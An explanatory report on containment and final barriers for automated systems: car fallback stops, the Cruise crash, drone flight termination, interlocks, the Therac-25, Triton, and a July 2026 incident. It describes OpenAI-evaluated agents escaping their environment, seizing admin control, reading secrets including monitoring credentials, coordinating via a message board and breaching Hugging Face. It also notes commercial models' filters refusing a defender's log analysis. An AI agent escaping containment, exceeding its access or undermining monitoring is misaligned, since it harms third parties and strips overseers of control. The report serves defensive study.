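The right place to stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, for example, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow shuttle in a city might halt immediately if its forward laser sensor is damaged. The simplest manoeuvres in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) are a straight stop and a stop within the lane. They leave the car in a worse place than the hard shoulder but require less of its sensors and software.

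Under the EU regulation, remote staff can ask the car to begin the minimal risk manoeuvre and, once it has stopped, to move at up to 6 km/h to a better place nearby. They are not allowed to drive it, and the automated driving system carries out both requests itself. This is the manoeuvre's chief weakness as a containment response, because the software that has to find a safe place may be the software that is misbehaving. A separate, simpler computer that can at least brake in the lane reduces the problem.

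The rules favour an earlier stop in car parks, where speeds are low. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits cars that park themselves to 30 km/h and requires them to go directly to the minimal risk condition if they detect damage or misuse.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) criticises the term "minimal risk condition" as overstated, because a stopped car is not necessarily at the lowest possible risk. SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the term, is not presented as a safety standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed correction to one table of the draft UN regulation on automated driving replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

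UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global rules for driverless vehicles and expected them to take effect in about a month. The draft UN Regulation No. 185, under which governments would approve automated vehicles, is taking longer. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object, so the regulation can't enter into force before late January 2027.

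A car can also reach the required condition but do harm on the way. In its April 2026 comments on the draft's reporting rules, *ADS* (2026), the engineering body SAE observed that companies had to report a failure to reach the condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict during the manoeuvre. Other provisions may well cover a serious crash, but a near miss during the manoeuvre could go unreported, even though such reports would help designers identify dangerous stopping rules.

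### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

In San Francisco, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, caused the best-documented injury from such a manoeuvre. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in the next lane and threw her into the taxi's path. Koopman assembled this timeline from the reports of two firms Cruise commissioned to investigate, the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent.

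| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
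| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the taxi is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to a spinning wheel and begins to stop the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software either pulled the taxi over after a collision or kept it where it was, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it pulled the taxi over. Cruise later published Exponent's finding that a mapping error had contributed, because the taxi didn't recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. The taxi's detection system had also missed the woman underneath, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal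 Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

The taxi had reached a stable stop but started moving again after a twentieth of a second. No remote operator could have intervened in that time with any stop button. The dragging ended early because the woman's body resisted the motion and made a wheel spin, which triggered a protection meant for a vehicle that can't move accurately. Without that protection, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

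Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving software and changed how the software classified collisions. According to the recall report, a taxi with the update would have stayed still in the same circumstances. Koopman recommends a broader rule, that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath. A brief wait for remote staff would be worth some blocked traffic. This rule seems right for a city street. Emergency responders, who arrived about eight minutes after the impact, asked the remote staff to keep the taxi in place.

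A designer could enforce the wait by cutting drive torque after any collision while keeping the brakes, lights and communications powered. The rule would need exceptions for places where staying still is deadly, such as a railway crossing, and each exception would make safety depend partly, once again, on how well the car perceives its surroundings.

The evidence for the sequence is strong, though the detailed reports came from firms that Cruise hired. Koopman advises readers to assume that these reports show the company in the most favourable light. That caution is justified because Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. But the facts about the second movement are unfavourable to Cruise, and the company's recall report and the prosecutors' account agree on them.

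The first impact is more disputed. Cruise calls it unavoidable in its summary. Koopman reports that Exponent found the taxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun braking the instant she entered its lane. Exponent also argues in its report that a human driver could not have reacted that quickly.

### Ending a flight on purpose

A small drone with four rotors falls if its motors lose power. Aviation regulators still accept deliberately disconnecting the motors in some circumstances, because a drone that flies away out of control may hit people or aircraft in an area where nobody has prepared for it.

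*Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022), from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), describes flight termination as an emergency measure. If a drone strays from its planned area, the operator first tries to bring it back. If that fails, a flight termination system ends the flight, typically by cutting power to the motors, so that the drone and its debris land inside a surrounding strip called the ground risk buffer. A parachute can soften the landing, but this method doesn't require one.

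The buffer has to be wide enough to contain the drone's fall after its motors stop. Without air resistance, a drone at a height of 100 metres would take about 4.5 seconds to reach the ground. If it was flying at 15 metres per second, it would travel about 68 metres sideways in that time, and every half-second of delay before the motors stop would add another 7.5 metres. The calculation is similar to the one for the coasting robot, except that the designer plans for a crash and chooses where it will happen.

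EASA wants the termination system to be separate from the flight controls. If a pilot triggers it from the ground, it needs its own trigger unit, its own receiver on board and a different radio band. If it triggers automatically, it must take the drone's position from a different system than the flight controls use. The two may share a power supply, provided that a loss of power would only bring the drone down inside the permitted area and that abnormal voltages can't disable containment. That exception makes sense for a drone that falls when its battery fails, but it could not apply to a crane.

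For drone operations at the second-lowest of six risk levels, EASA starts from a rate of fewer than one loss of control per 100 flight hours. It assumes that at most one in ten of these would carry the drone out of its planned area, which gives fewer than one per 1,000 hours. If the termination system fails less than once in 100 times, the drone escapes the buffer around that area less than once per 100,000 hours. EASA considers the one-in-ten figure appropriate where nobody has analysed the particular drone, so the final rate could be wrong if that figure doesn't fit the drone in use.

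EASA asks for at least ten successful activations on the bench and ten more after installation. Most drones of 900 grams or more also need flight tests. The tester must also run a further series with as many activations as are expected over the system's whole life, including routine checks, and must start again from the beginning after any failure. This is substantial evidence for a drone that needs 300 checks in its lifetime, because about 300 consecutive successes would give 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 100 attempts. The tests provide much weaker evidence if only 20 activations are expected, and the claim then rests mainly on the separation of the two systems.

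European standards bodies are working on common test methods. CEN's *Aerospace series* (2026), a draft standard on the means to terminate a drone's flight, went to a formal vote in April 2026.

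## Should the final barrier be a physical interlock or a logical gate?

A final barrier, such as a drone's flight termination system, is the last protection against harm from a misbehaving controller. It can be a physical interlock, a hardware device that prevents a hazardous action whatever the controlling software commands, or a logical gate, software that must approve each action before it takes effect. Hardware is harder to alter remotely, but software can distinguish acceptable actions from harmful ones in cases where a switch can't. Machines that can injure people usually need both, arranged so that no single fault disables both.

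### Switches, valves and programs

A guard switch is a physical interlock on a machine's door. The current that keeps the motor's power contacts closed runs through the switch, so opening the door breaks the circuit and the motor loses power. A hardwired relay likewise needs current in its coil to hold its contacts closed, so a cut wire or a dead power supply stops the machine. A relief valve works without electricity. A spring holds it shut until the pressure in a tank is high enough to push it open and let fluid escape.

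Logical gates range from industrial equipment to a few lines of code. A safety controller is a separate computer from the one that runs the plant. Its program reads sensors and orders a shutdown when a reading passes a limit. A software speed limit rejects or reduces any command above a chosen speed. For an AI agent, a policy check examines each tool call (a request to use an outside program) and might block payments to unknown accounts. Khan's gate is a policy check that sits outside the agent framework.

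| | Physical interlock | Logical gate |
|---|---|---|
| What it can distinguish | One or two physical quantities, such as a door's position or a pressure | Anything in its data, such as the payee, the amount, the time and earlier actions |
| How people change it | With tools, on site, one machine at a time | By editing a program or setting, often remotely and on every machine at once |
| How people test it | They trigger it and watch the machine stop, which interrupts work | Automated tests run constantly but can't cover every combination of inputs |
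| How it fails | Parts wear, stick or corrode, or staff bypass it | Design errors, wrong settings, crashes, or misuse of an administrator's account |
| What a simple fault does | A broken wire or lost power usually stops the machine, if the designer planned for it | A crash blocks actions only if the tools refuse anything the gate hasn't approved |

If a speed limit turns out to be wrong, a company with 500 robots can correct it in software on all of them in minutes, whereas a technician would need weeks to adjust 500 mechanical devices. But a mistaken or malicious software setting can reach all 500 robots just as quickly.

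A physical interlock is easier to test than a logical gate. A guard switch has only two states, while a gate with 40 yes-or-no inputs has about 1.1 trillion input combinations, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take 35 years. For a small gate, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that no input produces a forbidden output, which is a good reason to keep the final gate small even if the system behind it is enormous.

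### The Therac-25

The best-known evidence for hardware interlocks comes from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that treated tumours with beams of electrons or X-rays. Clinics had only eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that kept the machine within safe settings. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found that AECL gave more of this work to software in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all of the earlier hardware. One programmer had written that software over several years. Parts of it ran at the same time and shared memory without proper coordination, so the machine's behavior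 could depend on the exact timing of events.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner connect with two Therac-25 deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. They report that hardware interlocks limited the consequences on the older machine. Nobody recognised the error there until after the Therac-25 accidents. This is unusually good evidence because it comes close to an experiment in which two machines had the same fault and only one had the full set of interlocks. It also shows that interlocks can hide a software error until somebody reuses the software without them.

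AECL had analysed the machine's safety in 1983 but left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It did consider computer failure, apparently meaning only hardware failure, and assigned a probability of 10<sup>−11</sup> to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" without explaining the number. It also assumed that software doesn't wear out, which is true, but programming errors are present from the start.

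People continued to trust the machine after the first accidents. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small position switch, modified it and told users that the machine was safer. In November, a Canadian regulator asked for more hardware interlocks. Four more overdoses followed. After the first one at Tyler, in March 1986, AECL claimed that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem at the hospital. The clinic found no such problem, put the machine back into service on 7 April and had its second overdose four days later.

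In February 1987, AECL announced changes that included a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent protection against many hardware faults and software errors. The circuit doesn't have to identify the error, because any error that causes an overdose must produce too much radiation.

The case has limits as an argument for hardware. Better-designed software with its own checks might have prevented some of the overdoses, and an interlock protects only against hazards its designer foresaw. A device that looks like hardware may also depend on software. Leveson (2017) observes in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Operators should therefore check whether an emergency stop button breaks a circuit or sends a message to a computer.

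### What a relay can't distinguish

The Therac-25 circuit works because one measurable quantity separates danger from normal treatment, but payments have no such quantity. An agent's £9,000 transfers to a supplier and to a thief are nearly identical messages on the same cable, and a relay can only block both or neither. A logical gate can compare the account number with a list of suppliers, look for a matching invoice and hold any large payment for a person to approve.

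The gate's decisions depend on its data. If the agent can edit the supplier list, it can get the thief's account approved without changing the gate's program. The list therefore needs the same protection as the program.

Coarse interlocks also cause unnecessary stops in physical systems. A light curtain across a warehouse aisle stops the robot for a person, a pallet or a loose sheet of plastic. If 100 things cross the beam in a day and only two are people in danger, the other 98 stops are spurious trips. A camera system that recognises people could avoid most of these stops, but it would occasionally miss someone. The curtain is safer in principle, but only if the spurious trips don't lead staff to switch it off.

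### Guards that people defeat

Staff often bypass protective devices on industrial machines. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, questioned about 1,000 German safety experts and studied around 200 machines in detail. According to a summary on DGUV's website, the experts' answers indicated permanent or temporary tampering on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. Later accounts differ on whether the 37% refers to machines or to protective devices.

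A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected 839 responses between 2020 and 2022, mostly from safety professionals. Respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. This may not be a real improvement on 2006, because the estimate for wood and metal companies was still 39.6%. The percentages are rough because they are based on opinions rather than inspections, and DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media, but they would have to be very wrong for the problem to be unimportant.

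People seem to defeat safeguards mainly to get work done. Asked when this happens most often, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52.1% setting up the machine, and 51.1% repairs. Workers need to watch the machine move during these jobs, and a guard that stops all movement prevents that. The 2006 project found that some maintenance was impossible without bypassing a protective device. Newer machines have the same problem, and KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) concludes that designers should remove the incentive by providing safe ways to do these jobs.

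The newer survey had no direct question about spurious trips, but it did compare devices. Of the respondents, 45.4% reported that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as doors with switches. Only 14.9% reported the same for devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls, which DGUV says workers generally find less of a hindrance. This suggests an interlock is more likely to be working when somebody needs it if it obstructs people less.

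Just over half of the respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, an estimated 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. About a quarter of respondents (25.7%) reported that defeating safeguards had already led to an accident at a company they worked for or supervised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the survey, puts the national toll at about 10,000 injuries a year.

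Respondents most often chose "intelligent safeguards" as the remedy (72.4%). These include cameras that distinguish people from machinery and control systems that detect a defeated guard. In other words, many safety professionals want more logic in the barrier because a simpler one is too easy to resent and bypass.

### How often will a barrier fail when it is needed?

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, rates a barrier that acts only occasionally by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it doesn't work when needed. *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from the 61508 Association, an industry group, lists the standard's four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs). A barrier at SIL 1 fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, at between once in 10,000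 and once in 100,000.

The faults that matter here are dangerous ones that go undetected until a test or an emergency, such as welded relay contacts. Suppose that they arise at a rate *λ* of one per million hours and that a technician tests the device once a year, so the test interval *τ* is 8,760 hours. The chance that the device has failed is zero just after a successful test and rises almost steadily to *λτ*, or about 0.0088, just before the next one. The average is *λτ*/2, or about 0.0044.

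With a second identical channel, either channel can stop the machine alone. If the channels are fully independent and the technician tests both on the same day, the average chance that both have failed is (*λτ*)²/3, or about 0.000026. Squaring 0.0044 would give 0.000019, which is too low because the chance of having failed is highest for both channels at the same time, late in the year. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a set of course notes, shows that testing the second channel six months after the first lowers the average by 38%, to about 0.000016 here.

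Real channels are seldom fully independent. Both relays may come from the same faulty batch, or the same technician may wire both wrongly. Engineers represent such common-cause failures by a fraction *β* of all the faults, and assume that these faults disable both channels together. The sum becomes

*βλτ*/2 + [(1 − *β*)*λτ*]²/3

With *β* at 10%, the first term is 0.000438 and the second is 0.000021. The total is about 0.00046, and 95% of it comes from the common cause.

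| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Fails about once in |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, tested yearly | 4.4 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 230 demands |
| Two independent channels | 2.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 39,000 demands |
| Two channels, 10% common cause | 4.6 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 2,200 demands |
| Three channels, 10% common cause | 4.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 2,300 demands |
| Two channels, 5% common cause | 2.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 4,100 demands |
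| One channel, tested daily | 1.2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 83,000 demands |

The common cause makes the pair about 18 times more likely to fail and moves it from the SIL 4 band to SIL 3. In this simple model, adding a third channel of the same kind barely reduces failures, while halving common-cause failures nearly halves the total. Money for a third relay would be better spent on making the second one different from the first.

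Daily testing looks even better, and it favours logical gates, because a program can test a gate every night without stopping production. But the figure holds only if the test reveals every dangerous fault, and real tests miss some. Closing a valve, for example, shows that it moves but not whether it still leaks internally. In an example from the 61508 Association, a system with three pressure sensors, a safety computer and two valves reduces the risk by a factor of 717 if its yearly tests are perfect. With more realistic tests, which find 85% of the hidden valve faults and 90% of the hidden sensor faults, the factor falls to 295.

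A second channel that can stop the machine on its own also adds false stops. If each of the two channels trips falsely once in five years, staff will see about two false stops in that time. Many plants therefore use three channels and stop only when two agree, which filters out most single false alarms. If the channels are independent, this arrangement is three times as likely as the pair to fail on demand, with a probability of about 0.000077. Many operators would accept that because staff are less tempted to switch off a barrier that rarely trips falsely.

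These calculations are incomplete because, according to the course notes, IEC 61508 puts numbers only on random hardware failures. In the 61508 Association's example, the safety computer accounts for less than a thousandth of the total probability of failure, but that total would not include an error in the computer's program. AECL's analysis of the Therac-25 also left out programming errors.

Leveson goes further and argues that nobody can put a meaningful probability on a specific software flaw, because anyone who knew enough to do so could fix it. She prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify. The Navy lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none that the programme covered. We can't tell from that record how much the ban on probabilities contributed, because the programme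 also changed many other things. Probability calculations are still useful for comparing two arrangements of hardware, but not for calling a whole system safe.

They also assume that the barrier is switched on. A guard that staff have permanently defeated fails on every demand. If one machine in ten has such a guard, as the German respondents estimated, the average probability of failure across all the machines is at least 0.1. That is more than 20 times the figure for a single working channel, and adding a second relay behind the same defeated switch would not reduce it.

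### What two barriers may have in common

The 10% in these sums is an assumption about similar hardware, and two software barriers can share far more than that. Suppose each of two policy checks misses one forbidden payment in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, the pair misses one in a million. But if both load their rules from the same service, and that service supplies an empty list one time in 2,000, the pair misses at least one forbidden payment in 2,000, which is 500 times as many.

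A shared computer has the same effect. If the agent, its policy check and the program that monitors the check all run on one server, a fault or an intruder on that server can disable all three. A shared network is also a weakness if both barriers need it to deliver a stop command. Two checks that use the same AI model may misjudge the same request, even if they run on separate computers.

A shared administrator account is probably the easiest weakness to overlook, because it doesn't appear on a wiring diagram. A company may set separate speed limits in the planner, each robot and the warehouse's safety controller, but someone who stole that account could remove all of them.

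Two barriers can safely share a component if its failure can only cause a stop. For example, two relays that open when they lose power can use the same power supply, since its failure opens both and stops the machine. EASA relies on similar reasoning when it lets a drone's termination system share a supply with the flight controls. Sharing a supply in this way causes more spurious trips, which have their own drawbacks, but a supply failure doesn't prevent an emergency stop.

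### Triton and the limits of a programmable barrier

An adversary undermines the assumptions behind these calculations even more than a shared server does. Random faults rarely coincide with an emergency, but an intruder can disable the barrier first and then cause the emergency. An exploit that works against one copy of a program will probably work against every identical copy. Under such an attack, the barrier's probability of failure is close to 1, however low *λ* is.

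In 2017 attackers used malware called Triton to break into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers were meant to shut the plant down safely in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers reached them through the plant's other networks and gained complete remote control of the safety system. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

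Bugs in the attackers' software caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state without a physical disaster. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes two such emergency shutdowns. It also alleges that the attackers designed the software so that the plant could run unsafely while appearing normal. These allegations come from an indictment, and no court has tested them.

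The controllers helped protect the plant by shutting down when something went wrong, so programmable barriers can be useful. But the attackers' mistakes also protected the plant, and more careful attackers might not have triggered a shutdown. They could not have remotely reprogrammed a mechanical relief valve, because it works by a spring rather than software. The published accounts don't describe the plant's mechanical protections, so outsiders can't judge how much damage a successful attack would have done.

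The attack also shows why spurious trips can be dangerous. The FBI reports that the attackers used Triton in June and again in August, and that an investigation of the shutdown then revealed them, apparently after about two months undetected. Staff who are used to unexplained stops may restart the machine without looking for a cause, and so miss a stop caused by an intruder.

A gate needs protection from the agent it controls as well as from outsiders, because AI agents have already weakened monitoring meant to constrain them.

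### What the standards cover

IEC 61508 requires designers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards and risks, but refers them to separate security standards for anything further, according to the summary in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The third edition, which will replace the one from 2010, was close to publication in late 2026, after voting closed on 13 November. A draft on BSI's website adds that if a security assessment finds a foreseeable threat, designers must protect against it throughout the system's life. A high SIL is therefore evidence about random faults and disciplined engineering, and a buyer worried about intruders has to ask for separate evidence.

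The software part of the new edition adds requirements on regression testing, according to IEC. This means repeating earlier tests after each change to check that the change hasn't broken anything. Regression testing is particularly important for logical gates, whose main attraction is that they are easy to change.

For AI, the draft divides software technology into three classes, roughly by how well existing safety methods can handle them. It applies directly to the first class, and to the second only together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't list the third among the software it covers, although designers can still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs that software.

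ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which laid the groundwork for that specification, separates AI inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that guards equipment under AI control. This distinction helps in choosing a final barrier. A camera that uses AI to recognise people is part of the safety function, so somebody has to show that the AI is reliable enough. If a relay or a simple program limits what an AI planner can do, the main task is to show that the relay or program is reliable, and either is much easier to analyse than the AI.

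The report describes methods, while the new specification will set requirements for both arrangements, according to the project summary in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The specification is unfinished; comments on a committee draft of its third part, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. Until the specification is published, a designer who puts AI inside a final barrier has guidance but no settled international requirements.

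### Combining the two

A sensible design sets the outer limit in hardware and uses logic for decisions within it. In the warehouse, software could limit the robot to 0.3 metres per second near people and 1.5 elsewhere, while an independent device cuts the drive torque and applies the brakes above 2 metres per second. The software limits keep the work moving with few unnecessary stops. If they fail, the robot can only slightly exceed 2 metres per second, and the designer can calculate the stopping distance for that speed in advance.

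The software and hardware speed limits should use separate sensors. If they share one and its reading sticks at zero, the software will let the robot accelerate and the hardware won't stop it. The hardware limit also has to be high enough that ordinary work doesn't trigger it, or staff will eventually bypass it.

Hardware can also protect the logic. Some safety controllers have a physical key switch that must be in the "program" position before anyone can change the program. The FBI advises plants to control and audit these keys, and to show an alarm whenever a switch is in that position. With the key turned back and locked away, an intruder on the network should be unable to change the program if the switch works as intended. The alarm is important because leaving the key in the program position is convenient, just as taping down a guard switch is.

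A relay can also act as a watchdog on the gate, so that the machine stops if the gate crashes.

An agent that only makes payments leaves little for an interlock to measure, so its final barrier has to be mostly logical. The company can at least keep the gate on a separate computer, with an administrator who has no access to the agent. A physical button could require a person to be present for each large payment, although that person may still approve the wrong one. The company can also set a crude outer limit, like an interlock's, by having the agent pay from an account that holds only one week's money, say £20,000, with no overdraft. The bank can then stop the losses at £20,000 without knowing which payments are fraudulent. The limit lasts only until somebody refills the account, so whoever can refill it should not be able to edit the gate.

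## How did these responses work in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their intended environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts of their responses, which record in detail the use of termination, revocation and isolation against real AI agents. The agents controlled no machinery, so the incident provides no evidence about actuator disconnection.

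The chronology below follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to an evaluation run; on-call staff advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5–6 July | Responders take a compromised shared service offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild the service |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
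| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent system |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reaches OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the evaluation runs |
| 20 July, first hours | Responders end six pods, disable 311 repositories and remove 22 administrator accounts |
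| 20 July | OpenAI denies outbound access, blocks new runs of the evaluation and finds the link to Hugging Face |
| By 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all workloads of the model family involved |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and inference (running the model) for the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model |

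### The repair of 5 and 6 July

The shared service was an internal store of software packages that let agents install programs without direct internet access. It failed late on 4 July, and responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt version blocked the paths the agents had abused, restricted the requests they could make and no longer gave them a shared credential.

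This combination of revocation, isolation and repair worked against the known weakness. On 6 July the rebuilt service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. About 35 hours after the last attempt, agents reached the internet by exploiting a different weakness. Because evaluations had resumed only on 7 July, the repair had contained running agents for at most a day.

The responders had fixed a service, but they restarted the same kind of agents on the same kind of tasks. The agents had also been leaving one another messages in the package store, so one run could benefit from another's discoveries. OpenAI says the incident response leaders did not know about this message board at the time. The staff who investigated the 27 June alert had already identified it. Stopping the run that day would not have repaired the service, but it would have limited the damage over the following week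 and given staff time to consider why the agents were communicating.

### What Hugging Face could and could not stop

Hugging Face could close the weaknesses in its own systems, but it couldn't terminate the agents, which were running on OpenAI's computers. It didn't yet know whose agents they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. The company also began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

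The intrusion spread over a weekend. Hugging Face detected it with a system that uses a language model to sort security signals, and later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests that weekend alerts had been slower, but the disclosure doesn't include a detection time.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face again so that the credentials could be replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which shows that a service can revoke a stolen key without knowing who stole it. The matching credentials also helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same incident, as did the name of OpenAI's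 package server, which had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. If Hugging Face already had that name on 17 July, exchanging technical details then might have revealed the connection three days earlier.

It is harder to tell how much Hugging Face's measures did to end the attack. The company's technical timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, dates the last recovered action to 14:14 on 13 July. But activity had already fallen a day earlier, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the outside investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Many agent runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the investigation identified. The agents had also found little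 that helped with their tasks. Comparing activity before and after Hugging Face's response would therefore overstate the effect of revocation and rebuilding.

Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack. It first sent the attack logs to commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company then ran an open-weight model on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from being sent outside the company.

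### From the alert to the first stop

On 19 July, OpenAI's first stops came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account about eight hours after it was created. Because the monitoring tool's credentials were in a store the agents could read, an intruder with access to that store could also have interfered with the monitoring.

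The alert arrived at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on a weekend. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason for an operator to test a stop procedure on a Sunday.

About 280 hours passed between the renewed internet access on 8 July and the first stops, and only 2% of that time came after the alert. An instant stop at the alert would have saved only that 2%, whereas detection on 8 July could have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face. The final hours were still disproportionately important, because the agents greatly extended their control over OpenAI's own systems during them.

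OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. It says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own estimate, and staff who are paged may not stop the run. Staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, about two weeks before the breach. OpenAI has also adopted stricter rules on when its teams must pause an activity.

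### What each measure could not have done alone

| Response | What OpenAI did | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Process termination | Stopped the evaluation runs, ended six pods, and later shut down the whole model family | Stolen keys, extra accounts and stored messages, ready for the next agents |
| Key revocation | Revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July and removed 22 administrator accounts on 20 July | Running agents, and any ability they had to make new credentials |
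| Network isolation | Blocked the abused paths on 5–6 July; on 20 July denied outbound access and cut research workloads off from the package store | Activity inside the boundary, and keys and data already outside it |

Disabling the 311 repositories was closest to network isolation, though it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four responses. Agents had used the repositories as a message board, so disabling them cut a connection between agents. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, and OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. If responders had killed every running agent on 9 July but left the board in place, the next batch could have read the messages and continued the work. For the same reason, OpenAI had to block new runs of the evaluation as well as end the current ones.

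The six pods had to be handled separately because the models had created them. A command that stopped only the official evaluation runs could have missed them, just as killing an agent's main process can leave its child processes running.

Responders began stopping the runs before they removed the accounts. This order makes sense because an agent with administrator rights can create new accounts while staff delete existing ones. Responders also reinstalled the compromised machines and began rebuilding the whole cluster, though these steps were more repair than containment.

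OpenAI initially blocked outbound access for all workloads in that research environment. This broad measure presumably interrupted research unrelated to the incident, but OpenAI reports no effect on the availability of its products.

### Deleted accounts and a usable signing key

Someone who steals a signing key can use it to sign a forged token that identifies them as an administrator. A service that relies on the signature can't distinguish that token from a genuine one.

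Deleting an account or revoking the tokens responders know about does not stop a thief who has the signing key from signing another token, possibly for a different account. The thief can keep doing this until the service stops trusting the key.

OpenAI's agents obtained the package store's signing key on 13 July. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in the store, recovered the key from it and made themselves a new administrator token. This did not depend on the original runs still being active, so ending them would not have prevented it unless responders had also replaced the key or removed the copies of it.

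This event shows that the agents could regain administrator access without keeping an account or a hidden program in place. It happened before the 22 account deletions, so there is no record of agents returning after a deletion.

The remedy is to install a new signing key and make every service reject the old one. This also invalidates legitimate tokens signed with the old key, so users and programs must sign in again. Responders should first remove the intruder from the server that holds the key, or the intruder may copy the replacement. OpenAI went further and removed the package store from the research environment.

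### Finding everything that has to stop

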